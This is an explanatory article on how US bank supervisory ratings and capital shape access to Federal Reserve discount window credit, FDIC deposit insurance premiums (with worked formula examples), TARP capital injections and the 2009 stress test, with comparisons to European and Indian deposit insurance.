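Until 2003, the Federal Reserve's main discount window loan, called adjustment credit, usually had an interest rate 25 to 50 basis points below the federal funds rate, which banks charge each other for unsecured overnight loans. A bank could therefore have made money by borrowing from the Federal Reserve and lending to other banks. To prevent this, Federal Reserve officials banned such relending, asked borrowers why they needed the money and made them try other lenders first.

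Sound banks disliked having to seek money elsewhere before asking the Federal Reserve for a loan. Doing so revealed that they were short of money, and they still could not be sure of getting the loan. Anyone who then heard that a bank had gone to the Federal Reserve might conclude that nobody else would lend to it, an effect bankers and regulators call stigma. The Federal Reserve concluded that stigma had deterred some banks from borrowing even when they had good reason to.

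The Federal Reserve Board adopted a new design in October 2002, and it took effect on 9 January 2003. Sound banks would get primary credit at a rate above the market's, with almost no questions. The price would discourage unnecessary borrowing, so officials no longer had to. Weaker banks would get secondary credit on stricter terms. To decide which a bank can have, its regional Federal Reserve Bank works through roughly these steps:

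1. It checks the bank's capital. A bank that is less than adequately capitalised cannot have primary credit.
2. It checks the composite CAMELS rating. Under the 2002 criteria, a bank rated 1 or 2 almost certainly qualifies and a bank rated 3 generally does. A bank rated 4 qualifies only if an examination already under way shows that it has substantially improved. A bank rated 5 does not qualify.
3. It considers other information, including market prices where they exist, because the bank's condition may have changed since its last examination.
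4. If the bank does not qualify, it considers secondary credit. The loan must be consistent with the bank soon returning to ordinary lenders, or with winding it up in an orderly way.
5. If the bank is undercapitalised or has a rating of 5, it applies the time limits in the 1991 Act.

Every borrower must pledge collateral, and a Federal Reserve Bank is never obliged to lend. The Federal Reserve's *The Primary and Secondary Credit Programs* gives the current, shorter version of the test. In most cases, a bank must have a composite rating of 3 or better and be at least adequately capitalised.

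The sound bank from the matrix, with its rating of 2, would get primary credit. The weak bank has enough capital but a rating of 4, so it would normally have to ask for secondary credit.

| | Primary credit | Secondary credit |
|---|---|---|
| Rate in January 2003 | 1 percentage point above the Federal Reserve's target for the federal funds rate | Half a point above primary credit |
| Rate in October 2026 | 4%, the top of the Federal Reserve's target range | 4.5% |
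| Term | Up to 90 days (in 2003, usually overnight and at most a few weeks) | Usually overnight, longer if needed to wind up a bank |
| Questions asked | Usually only how much and for how long | Enough about the bank's finances and reasons to show that the loan fits the programme |
| Permitted uses | Any, including lending to other banks | Short-term backup funding or an orderly winding-up, but not expansion |

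The first row shows the biggest change since 2003. The Federal Reserve kept the primary credit rate at 4% in October 2026, according to *美联储10月贴现利率会议纪要* (Yicai, 2026), a Chinese news report on the meeting minutes. *Fed holds rates steady days before the midterms* (Gioino, 2026) reported that the Fed's target range was then 3.75% to 4%. The primary credit rate therefore no longer includes the full-point markup that was meant to keep sound banks from borrowing routinely.

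The extra half point on secondary credit is also a small penalty, about $1,900 on a one-week loan of $20 million. Having to explain itself and renew the loan every day probably matters more to the weak bank. One professor who commented on the 2002 proposal pointed out that collateral already protects the Federal Reserve from almost all risk, so only the effect of a higher rate on banks' behaviour could justify it. The Federal Reserve gave such a reason when it argued that a weak bank might use cheap loans to grow.

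### What else a bank can lose

Weak capital or a poor rating closes off several other things:

- **Brokered deposits.** Brokers place customers' money with whichever banks pay well, which makes it an easy way to grow fast. Only well-capitalised banks can accept these deposits freely. An adequately capitalised bank needs the FDIC's permission, and an undercapitalised one cannot take them.
- **Quick approvals.** Regulators generally reserve their faster procedures for new branches and mergers for well-capitalised banks rated 1 or 2.
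- **Longer gaps between examinations.** Banks that are less than well capitalised or have a rating of 3 or worse get more frequent visits.
- **Credit during the day.** The Federal Reserve lets sound banks overdraw their accounts for a few hours while payments go through. It already had criteria for this, and in 2002 it adopted the same ones for primary credit.

A downgrade from 3 to 4 may raise a bank's premium, end its access to primary credit and slow its applications, all within a few weeks and just when the bank needs to raise money.

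### Whether a gate can start a run

That timing is the main objection to making support depend on ratings. Suppose a bank rated 3 is losing deposits and plans to take out a 90-day loan. Examiners then downgrade it to 4, and it can now expect at most an overnight loan, which officials may decline to renew. If its large depositors find out, they have a new reason to leave, and the downgrade helps cause the failure that examiners were warning about.

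Regulators rely partly on secrecy to prevent this. Since 1993 the FDIC has restricted banks from disclosing their premium classifications, because anyone who knew a bank's classification could work out much of its supervisory rating. The Federal Reserve does not announce who borrows from its discount window at the time, but since 2010 the law has required it to name the borrowers after about two years.

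Despite this secrecy, a depositor can work out from a bank's published quarterly capital ratios that it has become undercapitalised and must therefore lose primary credit. A bank that suddenly stops taking brokered deposits may also attract attention.

The other safeguard is secondary credit, which a weak bank can still request on stricter terms after it loses access to primary credit. An overnight loan can pay departing depositors just as well as a longer one. Some commenters in 2002 wanted looser conditions, with lending based on the collateral rather than the bank's soundness. Another wanted to refuse banks rated 5 altogether or charge them much more.

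Nobody can count on secondary credit. A depositor deciding whether to withdraw today has to guess whether officials will think the bank can recover. If officials think it can't, letting it fail may be the right decision, since a longer loan would mostly help uninsured depositors get their money out at the FDIC's expense.

Limiting primary credit to sound banks may also affect how those banks are viewed when they borrow. *Revisions to Discount Window Programs* (Madigan, Reinhart and colleagues, 2002), a staff memo to the Federal Reserve Board, argued that the limit would reduce stigma, because nobody would have good reason to think badly of a bank for using credit that only sound banks could get. Several commenters disagreed, saying that a bank paying a full percentage point above the market rate would look as if it could not borrow anywhere else.

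The memo's argument works best if outsiders can tell which kind of loan a bank has taken, but then taking secondary credit reveals that a bank is weak. If outsiders can't tell, they suspect every bank that borrows. Suppose 95 of every 100 banks qualify for primary credit, and in a given month 2% of them borrow, compared with 40% of the other five. About two sound banks and two weak ones would then have borrowed, so someone who knew only that a bank had borrowed would put the chance that it was weak at about half.

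The Federal Reserve had some evidence that some sound banks would pay a higher rate for easy access. Around the start of 2000, it ran a temporary facility, open only to sound institutions, that charged 1.5 percentage points above its target rate. Madigan and colleagues counted 42 cases of borrowing for two to ten days in a row and 14 of borrowing for longer. These cases provide little evidence of what a bank would do in a panic, when being seen to borrow is most dangerous.

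Healthy banks are still reluctant to borrow from the Federal Reserve's discount window. In September 2026 the Fed's vice chair, Philip Jefferson, described ways to make them less hesitant (Saphir, 2026, *Fed's discount window supports market liquidity, Jefferson says*). One is an online portal that lets banks request loans without telephoning and now handles 60% of discount window loans.

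## 2006 to 2016: premiums computed by formula

In 2006, Congress let the FDIC charge safe banks again. The FDIC then needed to distinguish among the many banks in the top-left cell of the nine-cell matrix, so it used a formula that could give each safe bank its own rate.

### The 2006 formula

The FDIC (2006) set out the new system in a rule of 30 November 2006, under the Federal Deposit Insurance Reform Act of 2005. The act also forbade the FDIC to keep a bank out of the lowest-risk category for its size alone, as the FDIC noted in a later rule. A letter to banks, the FDIC's *Deposit Insurance Assessments* (2006), explained that four risk categories would replace the nine cells. From January 2007 banks paid these annual rates, in basis points:

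| | Rated 1 or 2 | Rated 3 | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | Category I: 5 to 7 | Category II: 10 | Category III: 28 |
| Adequately capitalised | Category II: 10 | Category II: 10 | Category III: 28 |
| Undercapitalised | Category III: 28 | Category III: 28 | Category IV: 43 |

The formula applied only to banks in Category I. For most of them, it combined five financial ratios with a weighted average of the six CAMELS component ratings. Capital and management count for 25% each, asset quality for 20%, and earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk for 10% each. A bank rated 2 for management and asset quality and 1 for the other components has a weighted average of 1.45. The FDIC uses these weights only for pricing.

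The FDIC's *Risk Categories & Risk-Based Assessment Rates* works through an example for a bank with that average. Each multiplier is the number of basis points by which the rate rises or falls when the measure increases by one unit.

| Measure | Bank's value | Multiplier | Basis points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform amount, the same for every bank | | | 1.95 |
| Tier 1 leverage ratio | 8.57% | −0.042 | −0.36 |
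| Loans 30 to 89 days overdue, as a share of assets | 0.60% | 0.372 | 0.22 |
| Nonperforming assets, as a share of assets | 0.40% | 0.719 | 0.29 |
| Net loan write-offs, as a share of assets | 0.079% | 0.841 | 0.07 |
| Pre-tax profit, as a share of risk-weighted assets | 1.951% | −0.420 | −0.82 |
| Weighted CAMELS average | 1.45 | 0.534 | 0.77 |
| Sum, before rounding | | | 2.13 |
| Addition for all banks in 2007 | | | 3.00 |
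| Premium rate | | | 5.13 |

At that time banks paid premiums on their domestic deposits. With $1 billion of them, this bank owed about $513,000 a year.

If examiners then marked the bank down by one full grade on every component, its average would go from 1.45 to 2.45. Its rate would rise by only 0.534 basis points, to 5.66, and it would pay another $53,400 a year.

The FDIC also limited the formula's effect by counting any sum below 2 as 2 and any sum above 4 as 4. Adding the extra 3 points gave the range of 5 to 7. Ratings alone could not have taken the example bank to the upper limit, because it would have needed an average of about 4.96, and a bank with nearly all 5s would have left Category I long before.

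Leaving the category was the expensive step. If examiners lowered the composite rating from 2 to 3, the bank's rate rose from 5.66 to 10 basis points, which cost it another $434,000 a year. At a composite rating of 4, the rate was 28 basis points, or $2.8 million a year. The formula had smoothed premiums among the safest banks, but for all other banks, premiums still jumped from one category to the next, as they had before.

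Capital affected the rate even less than the ratings did. A bank that raised its leverage ratio by one percentage point lowered its rate by 0.042 basis points, which saved $4,200 a year on $1 billion of deposits. A bank of that size would have needed more than $10 million in additional capital to raise its ratio that much.

These multipliers came from a statistical model of how often examiners had downgraded banks with given ratios to 3 or worse within a year. The FDIC (2015) later explained that it would have preferred to predict failures, but too few banks had failed between the early 1990s and 2006. The formula therefore mostly predicted examiners' downgrades, and it was likely to miss any kind of risk that examiners were slow to notice.

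The FDIC used a different method for large banks, generally those with at least $10 billion of assets, if a credit rating agency had rated their long-term debt. It converted the agencies' ratings to a scale from 1 to 3 and combined them with the CAMELS average, giving each a multiplier of 1.176. In the FDIC's example, a large bank with the same CAMELS average of 1.45 paid 5.25 basis points. Because of the multiplier, a CAMELS average one point worse would raise this bank's rate by more than twice as much as the smaller bank's. FDIC staff could also move a large bank's rate by up to half a basis point after looking at market prices and other evidence.

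### A wider base and steadier rates

The financial crisis of 2008 emptied the insurance fund, and at the start of 2009, in the middle of a recession, the FDIC more than doubled the lowest rate, from 5 basis points to 12. In 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which changed what banks paid premiums on and gave the FDIC more freedom to build up a large fund in good years.

Since April 2011, a bank has paid premiums on its average total assets minus its average tangible equity. This is roughly everything it has borrowed, rather than only its domestic deposits. For the small bank with $100 of assets, $92 of deposits and $8 of capital, the base is $92 under both rules. The change makes a large difference to a bank that also borrows from other sources.

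Two hypothetical banks each have $100 billion of assets and $10 billion of tangible equity. One has $90 billion of domestic deposits, and the other has $30 billion of deposits and $60 billion of other debt. The table shows what each would have paid at the lowest rate before and after the change.

| | Before: 12 basis points on domestic deposits | After: 5 basis points on assets minus tangible equity |
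|---|---|---|
| Bank with $90 billion of deposits | $108 million | $45 million |
| Bank with $30 billion of deposits | $36 million | $45 million |

The new base was much larger, so the FDIC lowered its rates at the same time to collect about the same total as before. After the change, a bank could no longer cut its premium by replacing deposits with other borrowing.

The FDIC also calculated, in *Assessments, Large Bank Pricing*, that a steady average rate of 5.29 basis points on the new base would have kept the fund above zero from 1950 to 2010, through both banking crises. The fund would have needed to reach about 2% of insured deposits before each crisis. It had never been that large, and in March 2026 it stood at 1.43%.

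To get there, the FDIC suspended the dividends it would otherwise have had to pay banks when its fund was large. It adopted lower premium rates for a fund above 2%, and still lower rates for one above 2.5%. It did not adopt a rate of zero because it argued that charging nothing would create moral hazard.

### The scorecard for large banks

Dodd-Frank also told federal agencies to stop relying on credit ratings, so the FDIC needed a new method for large banks. It abolished their risk categories and introduced a scorecard. There are two versions, one for most banks with at least $10 billion of assets and another for the most complex ones. The first works like this:

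1. The FDIC gives the bank a performance score from 0 to 100, where 100 is the riskiest. The CAMELS average counts for 30%, the bank's ability to withstand losses on its assets for 50%, and its ability to withstand a loss of funding for 20%.
2. It estimates how much it would lose if the bank failed, and turns the estimate into a factor between 0.8 and 1.2.
3. It multiplies the two to get a total score. Any total below 30 counts as 30, and any total above 90 counts as 90.
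4. It converts the total score to a rate.

Most of the financial measures have two cutoffs, which the FDIC took from the range of values among large banks between 2000 and 2009. For the leverage ratio, the cutoffs are 6% and 13%. A bank at or below 6% scores 100, a bank at or above 13% scores 0, and the score falls linearly in between. The FDIC's hypothetical Bank A has a ratio of 6.98%, so its score is 100 × (13 − 6.98)/(13 − 6), or 86.

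The FDIC computes two scores for loan concentrations and two for credit quality, and uses the worse score in each pair. Several banks asked it to average the scores instead. It refused because one measure of credit quality suits business lenders and the other suits consumer lenders, and an average could hide a problem that shows up in only one of them. For example, Bank A has high-risk assets equal to 162% of its capital and reserves, which is over the cutoff of 135%, so it scores 100 on that measure. The FDIC uses that score and ignores the bank's 76 on the other concentration measure.

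| Part of the performance score | Weight | Bank A's score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAMELS average of 2.2 | 30% | 50.60 | 15.18 |
| Ability to withstand losses on assets | 50% | 91.90 | 45.95 |
| Ability to withstand loss of funding | 20% | 48.96 | 9.79 |
| Performance score | | | 70.92 |

The FDIC estimates its own loss by assuming that depositors leave and assets lose value much as they did at banks that failed or nearly failed in the crisis. For Bank A, the loss is 23.62% of domestic deposits, which gives a loss severity score of 84.36 and a factor of almost 1.2. The total score is then about 84.9.

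The last step uses a cubic formula, so that each extra point costs more than the one before:

rate = lowest rate + (1.4245 × (score/100)³ − 0.0385) × (highest rate − lowest rate)

In 2011 rates ranged from 5 to 35 basis points, and Bank A would have paid about 30. If the bank had performed just as badly but its failure would have cost the FDIC very little, the factor would have been 0.8 and the rate about 12. Under the old matrix, the cost of a failure did not affect the rate.

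Ratings mattered less here than a bank's own figures. If examiners had given Bank A a perfect 1 on every component, its rate would have fallen only from 30 to about 22. The FDIC kept a limited power to change a bank's total score to account for factors the scorecard did not include, such as good collateral or a government guarantee.

The FDIC supported the scorecard by showing that its measures for 2005 to 2008 helped predict how risky large banks looked at the end of 2009. But the ranking used to measure that risk was partly a consensus of the FDIC's own analysts. They put banks that had failed or needed major government support at the bottom and used their judgment to rank the rest.

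### Pricing the chance of failure

After the 2008 crisis, the FDIC had hundreds of bank failures to study. In 2016 it replaced the formula for established small banks, those with less than $10 billion of assets and at least five years of federal insurance. The new statistical model estimates the probability that a bank will fail within three years. It is based on banks' financial reports and CAMELS ratings from 1985 to 2011 and on failures from 1986 to 2014, so it covers both the savings and loan period and the 2008 crisis.

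The table applies the 2016 multipliers to an invented bank with the same CAMELS average of 1.45.

| Measure | Bank's value | Multiplier | Basis points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform amount | | | 7.35 |
| Weighted CAMELS average | 1.45 | 1.519 | 2.20 |
| Leverage ratio | 10% | −1.264 | −12.64 |
| Pre-tax profit, as a share of assets | 1.0% | −0.720 | −0.72 |
| Nonperforming loans and leases, as a share of assets | 0.8% | 0.942 | 0.75 |
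| Repossessed property, as a share of assets | 0.2% | 0.533 | 0.11 |
| Brokered deposits above 10% of assets | 0 | 0.264 | 0 |
| Asset growth above 10% in a year | 0 | 0.061 | 0 |
| Loan mix index | 84.79 | 0.081 | 6.87 |
| Premium rate | | | 3.92 |

On a base of $1 billion, the bank owes $392,000 a year. A CAMELS average one full grade worse now adds $151,900 to that premium, nearly three times as much as under the 2006 formula. A leverage ratio one percentage point higher lowers the premium by $126,400, thirty times as much as before.

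The loan mix index measures how much a bank lends in risky categories. The FDIC multiplies the share of the bank's assets in each type of loan by the percentage of such loans that small banks wrote off between 2001 and 2014. Years with many bank failures count for more. The write-off rate is 4.50% for construction loans, 1.60% for business loans, 0.70% for home mortgages and 0.24% for farm loans.

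If the invented bank moved 10% of its assets from loans on existing commercial property, with a rate of 0.73%, to construction loans, its index would rise by 37.7 points. That would add about 3 basis points to its premium, or $305,000 a year, even if no borrower had missed a payment. Growing by 30% in the same year would add another $122,000. The FDIC would be charging for these risks when the bank took them, which it rarely did under the old matrix.

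The composite rating still sets a minimum and a maximum. The rates in the middle column applied until the end of 2022, and the FDIC then raised them all by 2 basis points.

| Composite rating | July 2016 to 2022 | Since January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 3 to 16 | 5 to 18 |
| 3 | 6 to 30 | 8 to 32 |
| 4 or 5 | 16 to 30 | 18 to 32 |

These limits keep a bank with good ratings from paying a very high premium because of its formula result, and a bank with poor ratings from paying very little because its figures look good.

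Bankers welcomed the end of the risk categories. A worse rating would no longer make a bank's rate jump, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC Issues Final Rule on Small Bank Deposit Insurance* (2016). This was roughly true of a downgrade from 2 to 3. If the invented bank's average rose to 2.8 at the same time, its rate would have increased from 3.92 basis points to 6, the minimum for a bank rated 3. The old categories would have charged it 12. But a further downgrade to 4 would have raised its rate to at least 16 basis points, an increase of at least 10 basis points, or $1 million a year.

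The formula also does not produce a fair price in Merton's sense. The FDIC first chose a range of 3 to 30 basis points and the total it wanted to collect, then fitted the model's results to them. The model therefore determines how premiums differ between banks, but their overall level depends on how much money the fund needs.

### Rates in force

The table follows the lowest and highest initial rates for established banks, in basis points, from the FDIC's *Historical Information on Assessment Rates*.

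| Period | Lowest | Highest | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 and 2008 | 5 | 43 | Domestic deposits |
| January to March 2009 | 12 | 50 | Domestic deposits |
| April 2009 to March 2011 | 12 | 45 | Domestic deposits |
| April 2011 to June 2016 | 5 | 35 | Assets minus tangible equity |
| July 2016 to December 2022 | 3 | 30 | Assets minus tangible equity |
| Since January 2023 | 5 | 32 | Assets minus tangible equity |

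The FDIC then adjusts the initial rate. A bank with long-term unsecured debt gets a discount of up to 5 basis points or half its initial rate, whichever is less. Large banks with weak capital or ratings pay up to 10 basis points more if they hold many brokered deposits. With these adjustments, rates run from 2.5 to 32 basis points for small banks and from 2.5 to 42 for large ones. Any bank that holds other banks' long-term unsecured debt pays a further charge.

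New small banks have too short a record for the formula, so they still pay premiums by risk category, at 9, 14, 21 or 32 basis points before any charge for brokered deposits.

The Kansas City Fed estimated that community banks were paying about $1.6 billion a year in premiums in mid-2026. In June 2026 the FDIC proposed cutting initial rates by 2 basis points for small banks and 1 basis point for large ones, according to Gibson Dunn's *Monthly Bank Regulatory Report June 2026* (2026).

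Premiums differ much more between good and bad banks than they did in 1993, when the worst paid 31 basis points and the best 23. The highest initial rate is now more than six times the lowest. But many banks still cannot lower their premiums by becoming safer. When the FDIC applied the 2016 formula to banks' figures for the end of 2015, it found that 58% of established small banks would have paid the minimum, compared with 27% under the old rules. A bank whose risk is well below the level at which the minimum applies can take more risk without paying more, which was also the problem with the top-left cell.

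### Formula or examiner

Bankers who commented on the 2016 rule wanted the FDIC to rely more on examiners. An examiner has visited the bank, knows its business and can see whether it lends carefully. The loan mix index treats every construction loan alike, whether the builder put up half the money or none of it, and ignores the bank's own history of losses. Some proposed replacing the index with the CAMELS rating for asset quality.

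The FDIC answered that examiners usually visit a bank rated 1 or 2 only every 12 or 18 months, whereas banks report their figures every quarter. It also argued that careful lending should show up elsewhere in the formula, in fewer bad loans and higher profits. Finally, a bank with low past losses may have been lucky in its location. Nobody knows which region the next property slump will hit, so the FDIC preferred to use average losses across the whole country.

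It also tested the bankers' suggestions. When it replaced the loan mix index with the asset quality rating, the rating did not help predict failure, and in some versions a better rating came with a higher premium. Banks' own recent loan losses predicted failure less well than the index did. There was a strong case for watching construction lending in particular, because small banks with at least half their assets in construction loans at the end of 2008 failed at ten times the rate of other small banks over the next five years.

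The FDIC then compared the whole formula with the system it replaced, using a score called the accuracy ratio. A score of 1 means every bank that failed within three years had ranked as riskier than every bank that survived, and 0 means the ranking was no better than chance.

| Ranking at the end of | Old system | 2016 formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| 2007 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 2008 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
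| 2009 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 2010 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 2011 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

At the end of 2006, the old system would have ranked a bank that later failed as riskier than one that survived about 67% of the time, and the new formula would have done so about 85% of the time. By 2010 the two were almost equally accurate. The FDIC attributes the earlier gap to ratings that had not yet caught up with banks' worsening condition early in the crisis, and to the old risk categories, which held rates down for banks with good ratings.

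The table probably overstates the improvement from the new formula, because the FDIC built the formula from data that included the same failures. The FDIC ran fairer tests on two disputed parts of the formula, using only information available before the failures happened. Its choices did as well as the bankers' alternatives or better, with the clearest advantage in the earliest years. These tests support the FDIC's choice of measures.

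Bankers had a better point when they objected that the next crisis might not resemble the last one, and the FDIC conceded this. Farm loans get the lowest weight in the index, though some commenters recalled that farm lenders failed in the 1980s. The formula also has no direct measure of what a bank would lose if interest rates rose, which is how the savings and loan crisis began. It accounts for that risk mainly through the rating for sensitivity to market risk, which is a tenth of the CAMELS average. If examiners lowered that rating by a full grade, a bank with an assessment base of $1 billion would pay about $15,000 more a year.

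A formula still requires judgment, because someone has to choose what goes into it. The FDIC left credit card loans out of the loan mix index because including them produced strangely high premiums for banks that made many of them. It also revised its treatment of reciprocal deposits, which banks exchange through a network so that large customers stay within the insurance limit. Its first draft in 2015 would have charged banks more for these deposits, and the FDIC received more than 400 letters objecting. The final rule exempts well-capitalised banks with a rating of 1 or 2 from the higher charge.

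Outsiders can check a formula more easily than they can check an examiner, but they can't check it fully without all of its inputs. One commenter ran its own statistical analysis to challenge the FDIC's and had to leave out the CAMELS ratings because they are secret.

On this evidence, the FDIC was right to use both financial ratios and examiners' ratings. The ratios gave earlier warning in 2006 and 2007, when ratings were still good. Examiners can notice fraud, weak management or new kinds of risk that do not appear in data on past failures. The weakness is that the upper limit on premiums for banks rated 1 or 2 applies even when the ratios correctly show a risk that examiners have not yet recognized.

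### Premiums in other countries

Canada adopted risk-based premiums in 1999 and much of Europe followed in the early 2000s, according to BasisPoint Insight's *Risk-Based Deposit Insurance Framework Could Reshape Bank Behaviour*. A 2014 European Union directive then required all member states to use them. Each national scheme multiplies a bank's insured deposits by a common rate and by a risk weight, which depends on measures such as capital, liquidity and asset quality. Guidelines from 2015 called for the weights to span at least the range from 75% to 150%. With that range, the riskiest bank in a country would pay about twice as much per euro of insured deposits as the safest.

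India kept a flat rate until 2026. Its insurer, the Deposit Insurance and Credit Guarantee Corporation (DICGC), is a subsidiary of the central bank and charged every bank 12 paise a year for each 100 rupees of deposits, which equals 12 basis points. DICGC's *Implementation of Risk Based Premium (RBP) Framework* (2026) replaced this from 1 April 2026 with four categories:

| Category | A | B | C | D |
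|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis points | 8 | 10 | 11 | 12 |

For most commercial banks, the category depends on supervisors' ratings, financial ratios and the likely loss to the insurance fund if the bank failed. A second model, for rural and cooperative banks, leaves out supervisors' ratings. Some small specialised banks, which account for less than 1% of premiums, stay on the flat rate for lack of data, according to the RBI, India's central bank. Urban cooperative banks under corrective action also pay the full 12 paise, as do new banks until they have a record.

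Commercial banks get a further discount of 1% for each year they have existed without serious distress, up to 25%. A category B bank with the full discount pays 10 × (1 − 0.25), or 7.5 basis points, according to DICGC's answers to banks' questions. The lowest rate in the system is 6 basis points.

No bank pays more than it did before, which probably made the reform easier to introduce but also keeps the range of premiums narrow. A bank in the worst category pays at most 12 basis points, twice the best rate. The age discount further weakens the link between premiums and risk. With the full discount, a commercial bank in category D pays only 9 basis points. A five-year-old bank in category A pays 7.6, slightly more than the 25-year-old bank in category B.

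DICGC leaves more room for judgment than the FDIC. It can override a bank's category after a warning from supervisors, the default of a large borrower or press reports of fraud, and the bank then pays the higher rate from the next half-year. DICGC is also stricter about secrecy. It tells only a bank's most senior people which category the bank is in, and banks no longer publish the premiums they pay, because anyone could work out the category from them.

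## From 2008: ratings and stress tests as conditions for public capital

Until 2008, a bank's CAMELS rating affected what it paid for deposit insurance and how easily it could borrow from the Federal Reserve. During the financial crisis it also began to affect whether a bank could get capital from taxpayers. In October 2008 the US Treasury opened the Capital Purchase Program, part of the $700 billion Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) that Congress had just authorised. The programme bought shares and long-term debt from banks so they could absorb more losses. By the end of 2009 it had put $205 billion into 707 institutions.

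The Treasury committed $125 billion, about 60% of the eventual total, to nine large firms before it had an application process, because officials considered them essential to the financial system. Every other bank had to apply for capital and be approved.

### How supervisors sorted the applicants

A bank applied to its federal supervisor for capital from the Treasury, and the supervisor had to judge whether the bank was viable without it. The supervisor was supposed to turn away any bank that could survive only with public capital.

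The supervisor looked first at the composite rating, the age of the last examination and a few financial ratios. One ratio limited nonperforming loans and repossessed property to 40% of the bank's capital and loan-loss reserves, and another limited construction loans to 300% of capital. The table shows the Treasury's initial guidelines, as described in *Opportunities to Strengthen Controls to Avoid Undue External Influence* (2009), a report by the special inspector general for TARP (SIGTARP).

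| Composite rating | Last examination | Financial ratios | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any date | Any | 1 |
| 2 | Within six months | Any | 1 |
| 2 | More than six months ago | Acceptable | 1 |
| 2 | More than six months ago | Unacceptable | 2 |
| 3 | Any date | Acceptable | 1, soon changed to 2 |
| 3 | Any date | Unacceptable | 2 |
| 4 or 5 | Any date | Any | 3 |

Two banks that applied in November 2008 could be placed in different categories even if both had a rating of 2 and nonperforming loans equal to 50% of capital and reserves, which was over the limit. A bank examined in June would be in category 1 and a bank examined in January would be in category 2, because the guidelines let a recent examination outweigh a bad ratio.

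Category 1 applications generally went straight to the Treasury. Supervisors usually told category 3 banks to withdraw. Category 2 banks, and any category 3 banks that stayed in, went to a review council on which the four federal bank supervisors each had a vote. (The fourth was the Office of Thrift Supervision, which no longer exists.)

A majority of the council could send an application on with a favourable recommendation, but one official told SIGTARP that the Treasury generally wanted at least three votes out of four. For requests under $50 million, the members could vote electronically, in which case all four had to agree. Treasury analysts checked every application the council sent on, a committee of senior officials voted on it, and an assistant secretary made the final decision.

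The council could approve a bank that missed a limit if something else counted in its favour, such as good managers or new money from private investors. The supervisors and the council recommended one especially weak bank partly because the law required the Treasury to consider small institutions that served people on low and moderate incomes.

### Who got through

Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, counted applications at each stage in GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2010).

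| Stage | Applications |
|---|---|
| Supervisors received | 2,895 |
| Supervisors sent to the council or the Treasury | 1,480 |
| Treasury received | 1,403 |
| Treasury funded | 738, from 707 institutions |
| Banks withdrew after the Treasury received them | 658 |
| Treasury did not approve | 7 |

The Treasury rarely had to refuse an applicant, because supervisors advised weak banks to withdraw. This spared the banks a formal rejection, but it also meant that nobody outside the supervisor's agency reviewed the decision. Three of the four supervisors recorded 518 withdrawals before the council or Treasury stage, of which they had recommended 252. The FDIC, which handled most of the applications, did not record why banks withdrew. Its inspector general found that one regional office had advised three well-capitalised banks to withdraw because it was worried about their management, although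 they met the Treasury's guidelines. The advice may have been sound, but the Treasury collected no information on such cases and could not tell whether another office would have decided differently.

Withdrawing an application was not a reliable sign of weakness either. By July 2009, 158 of the 325 banks that had applied through the Federal Reserve had withdrawn. Most of the banks that withdrew were viable and therefore eligible, according to the Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Board’s Processing of Applications for the Capital Purchase Program* (2009).

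GAO also examined the files of 567 institutions that received money. Of those with a recorded rating, 11% had a 1, 82% had a 2 and 7% had a 3. None had a 4 or 5. On average the ratings were nine months old when the bank applied, and about a quarter were more than a year old. The economy was deteriorating so quickly that a bank's condition could have changed greatly since a 2007 rating. Some supervisors waited for new examinations to finish, while others accepted old ratings for small banks with a record of careful lending.

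The auditors identified 66 of the 567 as marginal because they had a rating of 3, had missed a financial limit or were under a formal enforcement order. By August 2010, 39% of the 66 had missed at least one payment to the Treasury, compared with 20% of all participants. The criteria therefore helped identify weaker banks, but they were far from complete, since none of the four participants that had failed by then was among the 66. By June 2010, 78 participants were on the FDIC's list of problem banks.

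The special inspector general (SIGTARP) also checked whether outsiders had influenced the decisions. Members of Congress and others had contacted officials about 56 banks. The Treasury had funded 16 of these by June 2009, and 13 of the 16 met every numerical criterion. SIGTARP found no undue influence but could not rule it out, because officials had not recorded all their telephone calls and meetings.

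By February 2016 the Treasury had received $226.7 billion, almost $22 billion more than it had paid out, according to GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2016). This is weak evidence of how well the screening worked, because most of the money had gone to the nine firms that never went through it, and the general recovery helped both weak and strong banks to repay.

### The 2009 stress test

The first injections of capital did not end the panic. Investors wanted to know how much more the largest banks might lose, and CAMELS ratings, which supervisors were unwilling to publish, would not have shown this. In February 2009 the agencies began a stress test, which estimated each bank's losses and remaining capital in an assumed severe recession. It covered the 19 US bank holding companies (firms that own banks) with more than $100 billion of assets, which together held two-thirds of the banking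 system's assets.

In April, the agencies explained the method in the Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009). They started with two scenarios, one that matched the average of private forecasts and one that was worse.

| | 2009, forecast | 2009, worse | 2010, forecast | 2010, worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | −2.0% | −3.3% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Unemployment | 8.4% | 8.9% | 8.8% | 10.3% |
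| Change in house prices | −14% | −22% | −4% | −7% |

Past forecasting errors implied about a 10% chance that unemployment in 2010 would be as high as the worse scenario assumed. By late April the economy had weakened, and forecasters' average prediction for 2010 unemployment had risen to 9.3%.

The results appeared on 7 May in a companion paper, also called *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009). The calculation had four steps:

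1. **Losses.** Each firm estimated its losses for 2009 and 2010. The agencies suggested loss rates for each kind of loan, such as 3 to 4% over two years for the safest mortgages and 18 to 20% for credit cards. Firms could use other rates if they had evidence for them. More than 150 supervisors, examiners and economists then checked the estimates against their own. In the worse scenario the 19 firms would lose $599.2 billion, including 9.1% of their loans, a higher rate than in the 1930s.
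2. **Income.** The agencies estimated what the firms would earn before these losses, less what they would have to set aside for bad loans in 2011. The total was $362.9 billion.
3. **Capital target.** At the end of 2010, each firm had to have Tier 1 capital of at least 6% of its risk-weighted assets. It also had to have common equity, the ordinary shareholders' money that absorbs losses first, of at least 4%.
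4. **Shortfall.** A firm that would miss either target had to add the difference now.

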